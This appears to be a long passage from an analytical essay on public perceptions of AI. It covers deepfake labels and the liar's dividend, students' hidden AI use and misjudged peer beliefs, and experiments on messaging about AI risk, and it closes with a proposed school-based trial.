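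Labels on individual items spare people from having to detect AI-made media themselves. Their effect depends on what is labelled. PsyPost reports an experiment with political messages in which 92% of participants believed the label saying who or what had written each message, yet the AI label did not make the messages less persuasive. That is reasonable, since an argument for a policy is no worse because a machine wrote it. A video of a confession, however, is worthless as evidence if the confession never took place.

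People mostly fail to ignore a video even when they know it is fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the unlabelled deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's, and the deepfake with a specific warning still raised it by 0.91, more than a third as much. Even participants who believed the warning relied on the video. Some may have been playing along, since Carter, whose guilt they were rating, was fictional and they had been told little about him beyond the video. The researchers accept that this could explain part of the result.

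Spearing and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,250 British participants, who read about a fictional hit-and-run, including a statement by a local politician. Most then watched an AI-generated witness accuse the politician of being the driver. A warning that the video was probably a deepfake lowered viewers' belief in the politician's guilt, but they still thought guilt more likely than people who had seen no video did. An Indian accent made the witness more credible, possibly because flaws in an AI voice are harder to hear in an unfamiliar accent. The researchers had expected it to make her less credible to a British audience.

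The effect also occurs with real people. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) describes research in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage.

Labels can also make people doubt genuine videos. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* reports that after people watched labelled videos of Joe Biden, they correctly remembered 93.8% of the deepfake statements as fake but only 84.2% of the real ones as real. Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that the genuine recording of Carter was a deepfake, which lowered the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29. In their third experiment, with a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, the same false label lowered the rating only from 2.00 to 1.56,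 a difference that could be due to chance. If false labels do work, people caught on camera have a reason to claim that the footage is fake.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend, a term coined by the legal scholars Chesney and Citron, is the benefit a guilty person gains by calling genuine evidence an AI fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which is about the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who is shown on video giving an unlawful order and claims that someone cloned the audio. He may gain even if the judges don't believe him, presumably because the prosecutors must spend time and money proving the video is genuine.

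In 2023 Tesla's lawyers argued that Elon Musk should not have to testify about his recorded remarks on self-driving cars because he was a frequent target of deepfakes. *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI") (Βλαχάκης, 2026) gives examples of genuine videos dismissed as AI, including ones involving Tesla and Benjamin Netanyahu. Viewers sometimes dismiss genuine videos this way too. In January 2021 some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a video of him conceding the election was a deepfake, although he had shared it himself.

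Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the five main experiments on whether the excuse works, with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a reply the researchers had written, which claimed that the story was false or the video was a deepfake. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true these days, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

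The excuse worked when people had read about the scandal. Compared with saying nothing, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. An effect of 0.2 is modest. If you picked one person who had read the excuse and one who hadn't, the one who had read it would be more supportive about 56% of the time. Still, in the first experiment the share opposing the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%, which is a large drop for a single false statement.

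Among people who had watched the scandal on video, the excuse raised support for the politician in only one of four comparisons. In that comparison, from November 2022, the politician blamed opponents and support rose by 0.14 standard deviations.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it too early to conclude that video is safe from false claims that it is fake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine clips of two American politicians slurring their speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 after a deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after an apology.

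The gap is large, but the comparison is with an apology, which amounts to admitting to being drunk at work. Someone who said nothing might have done just as well as the liar. The researchers' analysis supports this. Only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference came through people thinking that the video was fake, which leaves five sixths to other causes, such as the damage done by confessing. Participants who had read one politician's apology rated his video 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" about whether it was manipulated, so on average they still weren't sure that the footage was real, even though he had admitted everything.

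The liar's dividend is the benefit liars get from being able to dismiss real footage as fake. It is useful evidence of shared awareness because the excuse depends on what other people know. "That video is AI" would have sounded absurd in 1995. A politician who says it today is risking his reputation on the belief that his listeners have heard of deepfakes, so the statement reveals what he thinks they know without a poll. If he also wants supporters to defend him, they must expect their neighbours to find the excuse believable. When people use the excuse openly and others repeat it, that suggests awareness has moved some way beyond private knowledge.

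The argument has weak points. A lawyer needs to persuade only one judge, who may be well informed when the public isn't. A speaker can also teach people about deepfakes while making the excuse, so they don't all need to know about them in advance. And the gains that Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured came mainly from written stories, where the claim was "fake news", an accusation that doesn't need AI. Politicians denied things successfully long before voice cloning existed, and in one of the experiments a plain denial did almost as well as the excuse, with a difference that could have been due to chance.

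Video is therefore the better test, since it's hard to deny what a camera recorded unless people know that video can be faked. The share of participants who hadn't heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, and the excuse's only success against video came in the later experiment. That fits the idea that the excuse grows stronger as awareness spreads, but the later experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalties run high. In that experiment, the other version of the excuse failed against video even though 92% of participants had heard of deepfakes, so hearing of them isn't enough. People also had to believe that this particular video could be one. Rerunning the experiment now, again comparing the excuse with silence, would show whether more people are ready to believe that.

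## What people think other people believe about AI

A politician who dismisses a real video as AI-generated is guessing that his listeners know AI can make such videos. Researchers can ask people to guess what others know or believe, then check the guesses. Few have done this for AI, and most of those asked about its use, such as whether classmates do their coursework with it. Hardly any asked about its dangers.

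### Asking and subtracting

Researchers ask each person for her own view and for the share of a group she thinks would give the same answer, then compare the average estimate with the actual share. If 60% of a town worries about AI and the average guess is 35%, the townspeople underestimate one another's worry by 25 points. This is pluralistic ignorance if nearly all of them guess too low. Some researchers pay a bonus for close guesses so that people think about the answer instead of giving the figure they would like to be true. The laboratory games suggest that people act mostly on this one estimate.

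People's guesses about how many others know about AI can be wrong even when they have no particular misconception about AI. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) note in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* that people generally overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. Suppose every guess lands halfway between the truth and 50%. If 90% of adults have heard of chatbots, the average guess will be 70%, a 20-point gap that has nothing to do with chatbots. Researchers can check for this by asking the same people to guess a known, unrelated share, such as the share of households that own a dog.

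A survey can check people's guesses against their own behavior only if they represent the group they are guessing about. For *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 American online workers in November 2024 what share of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone. The average guess was 42.4%, but 45.7% of the workers had done so themselves in the past two weeks. The paper concluded that people underestimate how common this is, although it compared guesses about all Americans with use among online workers.

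I doubt that their workers resembled the country, since 72% of them had used a chatbot in the past two weeks.

The workers' guess that 42.4% of Americans had written messages with generative AI was probably too high. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) cites an estimate that only 45% of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI at all by late 2024, so nearly every user would have had to write messages with it for the guess to be right.

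*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), published in June in the Journal of Applied Social Psychology, is the most direct test of how people judge others' opinions about AI. It reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 261, 247 and 253 participants. Participants consistently underestimated how favourable others were to AI, which made them less willing to adopt it themselves. The effects were medium-sized, which usually means about half a standard deviation. This was partly because people who thought others disliked AI expected less from using it and saw more risk in it.

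The experiments measured what people intended to do, and people often don't act on their intentions. The result also doesn't mean that the public likes AI. In Pew's polling, about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about it, so people who think many others have doubts are right.

### Students and their classmates

For *Underreporting of AI use*, presented at a conference in April 2026, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used AI, and 90% said the average student on campus did, according to KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* Imas said in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that the median answer for peers was four to five days a week, while students' most common answer for themselves was zero to one.

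Every student is also somebody's peer, so if students answer honestly about themselves and guess well about their peers, the two sets of answers should roughly agree. The 60% and 90% figures are a poor test of this. If exactly 60% of students used AI and all students knew it, every one of them could correctly say that the average student uses AI. The survey would then show 60% against 100% without anyone lying or guessing wrong. The answers about days per week are harder to explain this way, so there probably is a real mismatch.

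Ling, Kale and Imas think students hide their AI use. They showed the gap to 98 other undergraduates and asked what caused it. Many said students were ashamed, because admitting to AI use meant admitting that they were lazy or couldn't do the work alone. One thought students feared expulsion. Imas estimates that about 90% of students use AI, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops when he walks to the back of his classroom.

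The other explanation is that students overestimate how much their peers use AI. An open ChatGPT window is easier to notice than the absence of one, and one of the 98 students suggested that a small group of heavy users makes everyone think the habit is universal. KQED reports that students make the same mistake about drinking, and those who think everyone else drinks heavily are more likely to do so themselves. The 98 students' theories can't settle which explanation is right, because they were guessing about other students too.

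### Hidden use or overestimated use

The true share at Chicago was near 90% if the gap comes from hidden use, and near 60% if it comes from overestimation. The best way to find out which is to compare answers with records. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of how people misreport sensitive behaviour, concentrates on studies that could check individuals' answers this way. A university that provides AI accounts could count how many students log in, but it would miss those who use their own accounts.

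Without records, researchers can let students hide behind chance. Each student flips a coin in private. On heads she answers yes whatever the truth is, and on tails she answers honestly. A yes then reveals nothing about her, but if a share u of students uses AI, the share answering yes should be

0.5 + 0.5u,

which is 80% if u is 60%, and 95% if u is 90%. With 338 students, the margin of error is about four points, so the two explanations would be easy to tell apart. Imas cautions that this works less well when people don't want to admit something to themselves. Such techniques can also confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive than it did before, according to the *Atlas*.

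A survey could also ask students to guess how many of their classmates use AI and how many will admit it. The researcher can pay for accuracy on the second guess, because the survey itself records how many students admit using AI. If students guessed 90% and 60%, and 60% did admit it, their accuracy on the second guess would be some reason to trust the first.

Contractor and Reyes surveyed 634 students at Middlebury College in Vermont in the winter of 2024–25, at about the same time as the Chicago survey, and found that 82.7% had used AI that semester. A student newspaper's survey that spring found 85.2%, and Contractor and Reyes also cite a figure of 87.5% for Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The 60% at Chicago looks low by comparison, which suggests that some students there hid their use, unless they understood the question more narrowly.

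But Middlebury students were good at guessing. On average they thought 64.5% of their fellow students used AI regularly, and about 60% reported using it at least a few times a month. Hiding one's own use and overestimating other people's would both widen the gap between guessed and reported use. The small gap is therefore evidence against both at Middlebury, unless the usual tendency to underestimate large shares lowered the guesses.

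Hidden use can't explain every such gap. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked people how likely they and others were to use AI tools that write messages or alter a voice or face (*Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*). In the second study, 765 American adults gave others an average rating of 71 out of 100 and themselves 40, according to Setionago (2026), *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*. The researchers collected the data in 2021 and 2022, when few people had much AI use to hide. Participants may have wanted to look good, but many must also have overestimated others' use or underestimated their own.

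Imas expects the bias to reverse in workplaces where employers encourage AI, because employees will exaggerate their use. A survey commissioned by the training company Multiverse seems to show managers overestimating employees' use. HRreview's *Leaders ‘overestimate’ how much workers use AI* reports that 59% of leaders believe employees work with AI daily, while 42% of employees say they do. Like Chicago's 60% and 90%, these figures can't be compared directly, because one is the share of leaders who hold a belief and the other is the share of employees who say they use AI daily.

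### Why people hide it

Someone who admits to using AI for a personal message has good reason to expect harsh judgement. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, participants read an email from Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application for a nanny job. ChatGPT had written all the emails. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written the text alone, some that a chatbot had written it, and some that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, diligence and intelligence.

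| What participants heard | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Zero is the average across all the groups, and the units are roughly standard deviations. If you picked at random one participant who believed Alex wrote the email and one who believed a chatbot did, the first would think better of Alex about 88% of the time.

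People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex as if no chatbot could have been involved. Yet when the researchers later asked, the participants guessed that about four in ten Americans had used one for messages. They knew about the practice in general and didn't apply it to the email in front of them. Those who heard that it could be either did discount Alex somewhat. The ratings imply that they put the chance of a chatbot at

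(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2.

That may well be reasonable, because people who have used a chatbot to write one message don't use it for all of them. A sender therefore loses almost nothing by keeping quiet about using AI and a lot by disclosing it. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes a similar test by the software company, in which workers rated a colleague's email with or without a note about AI.

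*Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, sometimes by closing tabs or dimming their screens. They felt guilty about hiding it but didn't admit it. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. In the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, Kale says students feel they need AI to keep up but get the impression from peers and professors that using it is bad.

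The fear of judgement is a second-order belief, and it could be wrong. The questionnaire in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) includes the statement that others view students who use AI unfavourably. To find out whether that is true, a researcher would also have to ask students what they think of classmates who use it. If most of them don't mind, students who hide their AI use are avoiding disapproval that hardly exists, and their hiding keeps others from finding that out. A student could then correctly believe that nearly everyone uses AI while wrongly believing that nearly everyone disapproves of it.

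Polls about disclosure can make people look more hypocritical than they are. In The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*, 46% of 7,200 adults said they would not disclose AI's role in work under their own name, and 54% said others should disclose it. The article presents this as a contradiction, but the two figures add up to 100%, so it's possible that no one in the poll held both views.

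### The missing question about danger

Nobody seems to have published a survey in which people estimate what share of others worry about the dangers of AI or want the government to regulate it, though this is the measurement that matters most to a would-be campaigner. Even the polls that followed the extinction warning of September 2026 seem to have covered only people's own fears.

Survey questions about how AI affects other people can be mistaken for questions about what other people believe. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked 2,519 American adults how risky AI is. Of these, 48.6% said it was very or extremely risky for society, 34.7% for the average American, and 24.1% for themselves. Someone could think that AI puts the average American in great danger and that the average American doesn't know it. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged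 sword*, similarly asked 1,004 Americans how ChatGPT affects them and how it affects others.

One survey did ask a true second-order question, about whether AI could be conscious. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel, and what they thought others in their group would say. Some participants gave the probability that such a system would exist by a certain date, and the median member of the public said 5% for 2024, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. The others named the year by which the probability would reach a certain level. For 50%, the median year was 2050 among both the researchers and the public.

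Both groups tended to think that others expected conscious AI sooner than those others did. But when asked for a year, each group accurately guessed its own median answer. People can evidently estimate opinion on an unfamiliar subject fairly well, at least when they are guessing about their own group and most of its members are unsure.

Surveys could do the same for beliefs about AI's danger by adding one question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. It could also have asked respondents how many out of 100 Americans they thought would say so.

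### What climate opinion suggests

Researchers have asked that question about climate change. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, had 6,119 Americans estimate how many other Americans worried about climate change and supported various policies, then compared the guesses with Yale University polls from the same year. The same company collected both sets of data using identical descriptions of the policies, so a flattering description should have raised the guesses as well as the support.

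| | Actual share | Average guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change | 66% | 43% | 23 points |
| Green New Deal, a package of climate and jobs measures | 66% | 38% | 28 points |
| Carbon tax, with the money returned to taxpayers | 67% | 37% | 30 points |
| Wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% | 37 points |

Between 79% and 88% of participants, depending on the question, underestimated how many people held the majority view. Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 percentage points lower than Democrats', but even Democrats thought that fewer than half of people held these views.

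The tendency to underestimate large shares explains only part of this gap. It moves guesses towards the middle, so it could lower 66% to 50% at most. The average guess for the Green New Deal was 38%, so at least 12 points of the 28-point gap must have another cause. Sparkman and colleagues found bigger errors among people who opposed the policies, lived in more conservative states or followed conservative news. They also mention an older finding that people's idea of public opinion can lag actual opinion by decades, especially when opinion has changed and the law hasn't.

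Geiger and colleagues found that people in 11 countries underestimated others' pro-climate views, by 7.5 points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) cites a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, while the average guess was that 43% were.

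If Americans underestimated support for AI regulation as badly as they underestimate support for the Green New Deal, they would put the 65% support Annenberg found at about 37%, mistaking a majority view for a minority one. If the gap were the size of Indonesia's, their average estimate would be about 57%, which still correctly identifies support as the majority view.

The gap may be smaller for AI, because part of the climate gap seems to come from party politics, and AI doesn't yet divide the parties in the same way. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump, 24% said "about the same" on AI regulation, the largest share for any policy area. But people who see few laws restricting AI may conclude that few others want them, as seems to have happened with climate change.

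It is not clear whether people will overestimate or underestimate how many others worry about AI. The climate surveys suggest they will underestimate it. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* suggests the opposite, because people who think others like AI less than they do will probably think others worry about it more. Both could be true of different questions, since people might overestimate how much their neighbours dislike chatbots but underestimate how many want a law regulating AI.

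Chatbots might be a cheap substitute for the missing survey. Powdthavee and Geiger had four AI models estimate people's guesses about support for climate action in 125 countries. When given each country's actual level of support, the best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by about five percentage points on average. The researchers could check these estimates against real surveys, but no survey exists to check estimates about AI risk.

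Correcting a misperception may also have less effect than the size of the misperception suggests. Geiger and colleagues told some participants how many of their compatriots believed that humans cause climate change. This made them slightly more willing to voice their own opinion, by about 0.05 standard deviations, but had little or no effect on whether they would change their lifestyle or whether they wanted the government to give the issue higher priority. Powdthavee and Geiger describe the wider evidence as mixed, with corrections working best when the misperception is large.

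## Experiments that tell people about AI risk

Some researchers have told people about the dangers of AI, rather than correcting their guesses about one another, and measured what changed. They used slogans, headlines and a live speaker to describe dangers ranging from lost jobs to human extinction.

### Slogans and petitions

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which AI dangers would get Americans to sign a petition or contact their local representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last. Most demographic groups ranked extinction last or second to last,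 though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

This method ranks messages well because respondents can't call them all compelling. But it only compares the messages with one another, so one of the 18 would have come first even if none of them would have gotten anyone to sign anything. Respondents also had to guess what would move them to act, and the focus groups suggest that such guesses can mislead. People in those groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own work with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

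Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which an AI therapist left the speaker unsure what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about average.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a stronger test in March 2026. In a funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its director had pointed out that most people tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but hardly any join a campaign. The lab registered its plan in advance and randomised what 3,467 British adults read about the harms of AI. It tested 11 arguments and measured people's willingness to act.

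*The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026) gives the lab's own account. Damage to the environment made people most willing to act, scoring 100 on the lab's index. Job losses, the danger people mention most often without prompting, scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38, and extinction came last at 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

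The lab seems to have scaled the index so that the leading argument gets 100. Extinction's score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that it moved 14% of readers, and it could still have moved a fair number. The petition is also too imprecise to detect small differences between arguments. If the lab split participants evenly, about 315 people read each argument, and with a quarter of them signing, the margin of error on the difference between two arguments is about seven percentage points.

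Extinction came last in both the American and British studies, but their results on jobs differ. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include the environment among their six themes, so jobs came first on a shorter list. Other evidence also suggests that the environment is a strong theme. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur, negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidising AI, and it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

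None of this shows that people who act know more about AI. Someone can sign a petition against a data centre because of its water use without learning anything about what its computers can do. People can also become convinced that AI might kill everyone and do nothing, because they can't see what their signature would change.

A later trial by the same lab found this kind of split between opinion and action, though its subject was the right to protest. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, gave 3,493 British adults either a text that defended protest in one of five ways or an unrelated text. They wrote more than 30 texts for each approach so that the results wouldn't depend on one badly written text. All five approaches made people's attitudes to protest rights more positive. Only one, which gave examples of protests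 that had worked, got more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP. It raised the share who did so by two percentage points, but it changed attitudes least.

That fits the case of the parents and their letter, where doubt that it would succeed held them back. The two-point rise is also a useful guide to what a short text can do, and most people who read a good one don't act.

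### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics think talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention away from what AI is already doing. Domino and Weedon (2026) made this complaint in *Who Is AI Risk For?* in September 2026, after warnings from the heads of AI companies had dominated the news for two weeks.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, had already tested the idea on individuals in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people recruited online. Participants saw five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

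The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What participants rated | Experiment 1 (3,000 Americans) | Experiment 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Experiment 3 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
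| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1 to 10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms, 1 to 10 | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

A rise of 0.25 would result if one reader in four moved up one step on the five-point scale, which is a decent effect for five headlines. In the third experiment, participants rated the same thing from 1 to 10, and the rise was 0.31. That is about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it could be due to chance.

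The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold and didn't recur in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test. The fall was therefore probably noise, although the third experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect found only in Britain.

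A reader can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. Domino and Weedon worry mostly about such institutions, so the experiments don't refute them.

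The ratings may also help explain why extinction does badly as a campaign message. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of any of these for AI. A simpler explanation is that many people don't think extinction will happen. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms and less within AI's capability, but they expected its impact to be about the same if it occurred, so they were evidently willing to consider how bad it would be.

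The difference matters to campaigners, because evidence can persuade someone who doubts a danger, but someone who can't bear to think about the danger will avoid the evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves note that *The Day After*, a frightening 1983 television film about nuclear war, helped to mobilise the public. They think it worked because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If that is right, people can face reminders of death when the danger seems real to them.

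All of these studies took place before AI began solving some of the hardest open problems in mathematics and before the extinction warning of September 2026, so their rankings may be out of date.

### An evening at Harvard

A talk lasts longer than a headline and gives people a chance to argue back. On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had the last 13 minutes.

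In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 89 people estimated, both before and after the event, the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the rise look larger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint, so 40–60% became 50% and 60–80% became 70%. The median therefore jumps 20 points when the middle participant's answer moves from the first of these ranges to the second. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down.

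The change depended on how much people said they had heard about the subject before.

| Had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts is based on only two people, but it is plausible that people who have already heard the arguments have less reason to change their minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts' concern rose only slightly after they read articles about AI safety, by an amount that could be chance. The Harvard survey may exaggerate the pattern because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds may have decided in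 hindsight that they hadn't known much.

The people at this talk had chosen to come, and they weren't typical. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Their median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the researchers weren't asked to assume unimpeded development.

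The selection could bias the result in either direction. People who choose to attend an evening event about extinction may be unusually easy to persuade, or they may have already made up their minds, in which case a more ordinary audience would have changed their views more. Only about half the audience answered both surveys, and the 40 people who answered just the first may include some who were unimpressed.

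There was no control group to show how much people's answers drift without a talk, but random drift alone can't explain this result. If each of the 35 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of at least 29 going up would have been about 1 in 17,000. So something about the evening raised people's estimates, but nobody can say how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some of it may have come from answering the same question twice, or from feeling obliged to give a higher number after a speaker had spent an hour arguing for one.

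Comparing the results with those from an audience at an unrelated talk would have dealt with the first problem but not the second, because that audience would not have felt the same pressure. The best way to deal with the pressure is to ask people again after they have gone home. It would also help if people with less at stake did the measuring, since the two researchers were the speaker and the moderator.

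*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, an older study led by Tabi Ward, has the same problem. It measured the concern of 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia before and after they read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. Concern rose after every story, but no control group read an unrelated story, so being asked twice could explain some of the rise. The study also compared two versions of each story, one about a single victim and one with statistics. This comparison is sounder because any effect of being asked twice applies to both versions. The researchers recommend vivid stories, ideally about identifiable victims.

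### Whether the effects last

It is unknown how much of these effects lasted. Hoes and Gilardi measured people's views in the same survey that showed them the headlines, and Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience at the end of the evening. Neither team surveyed people again weeks later. The British participants signed their petition before the study ended, so their signatures were real actions but don't show whether they stayed interested. Trippenbach and colleagues measured a ranking, so they had no change in belief to track.

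The Harvard data hint that the effect of hearing arguments about AI risk may fade. An hour of argument raised the estimates of people who had heard a little by 12 points. If rises like that usually lasted, people who had already heard a great deal should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference before the event, and afterwards the newcomers gave the higher estimates. Earlier exposure may have worn off, but people who had read more may also have read the counterarguments, and newcomers who attend such a talk may be unusually worried to begin with. With 89 people, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the 12-point rise would last a month.

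### The same message in private and in public

A larger gap is that these studies can't show whether a warning about AI does more when people know that others have received it. The online participants each read alone, with no idea who else was reading. The Harvard audience sat in one room, where everyone could see the others listening, but Kestin and Soares didn't ask what people thought the rest of the room believed, and had no group that heard the same arguments alone.

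A trial could test this by sending the same film about the dangers of AI to parents at many schools. The researchers would invite parents to an evening in the school hall without naming the film, so that its subject doesn't affect who comes. Everyone would watch one ten-minute film in the hall and get a link to another when they got home. The researchers would randomly assign each school one of four versions.

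| Version | In the hall | On the phone afterwards | What parents can infer about one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Road safety | Food allergies | Nothing about AI |
| Phone | Road safety | AI | Very little |
| Phone with a note | Road safety | AI, with a note saying that every parent has received this film and this note | That all the others were told too |
| Hall | AI | Road safety | That all the others watched it |

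A week later, the parents would get two requests. One would be an anonymous petition for stricter AI laws, which a parent could sign without caring what her neighbours think. The other would be an open letter to their representative, sent only if half of them sign. The school would publish the letter's signatures even if too few parents signed, so that signing a failed letter has a downside, as it did for the hundred parents.

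If common knowledge matters, parents who saw the AI film in the hall should sign the letter much more often than those who saw it on the phone, but be no more worried about AI and no more likely to sign the petition. If they are also more worried, watching in the hall probably made them pay more attention or feel pressured, and the extra signatures on the letter would be hard to interpret. The note tests whether people have to see one another for the effect to occur. Players in the canteen game treated several levels of shared knowledge as though it were common knowledge, so a note might work nearly as well as a hall.

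Before the two requests, the researchers should ask each parent how worried she is, how many of 100 parents at the school she thinks are worried, and how many she thinks will sign. The last two answers would show whether the hall worked by changing what parents believed about one another. These questions could make parents think about other parents, so only a random half of the schools should get them. Everyone should answer the survey again six weeks later.

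The trial would need many schools. Parents at one school affect one another, and a letter like this tends to attract either most of them or hardly any, so the sensible thing to count is the share of schools whose letter succeeds. Suppose that share is a with the phone and b with the hall. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each version needs about

7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

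schools. If a tenth of letters succeed with the phone and four tenths with the hall, that is 7.85 × 0.33 / 0.09, or 29 schools per version and 116 in all. If the hall only raises success from one tenth to two tenths, it is about 196 schools per version. The loudspeaker in the market game had a larger effect than either of these, though in a much simpler setting.

Parents who watch the film on their phones may talk about it at the school gate, or guess that everyone got the same link. Either would shrink the difference between the parents who watch on their phones and those who watch in the hall, so a small difference wouldn't show that common knowledge is unimportant. The researchers should ask parents who they talked to about the film.

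Watching the film together in a hall could also lead fewer parents to sign the letter than watching it alone. If half the room laughs, every worried parent learns that many others aren't worried. The researchers should record how each audience reacts, and show the film in enough halls to include audiences that laugh and audiences that don't.

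## The extinction warning of September 2026: polls before and after

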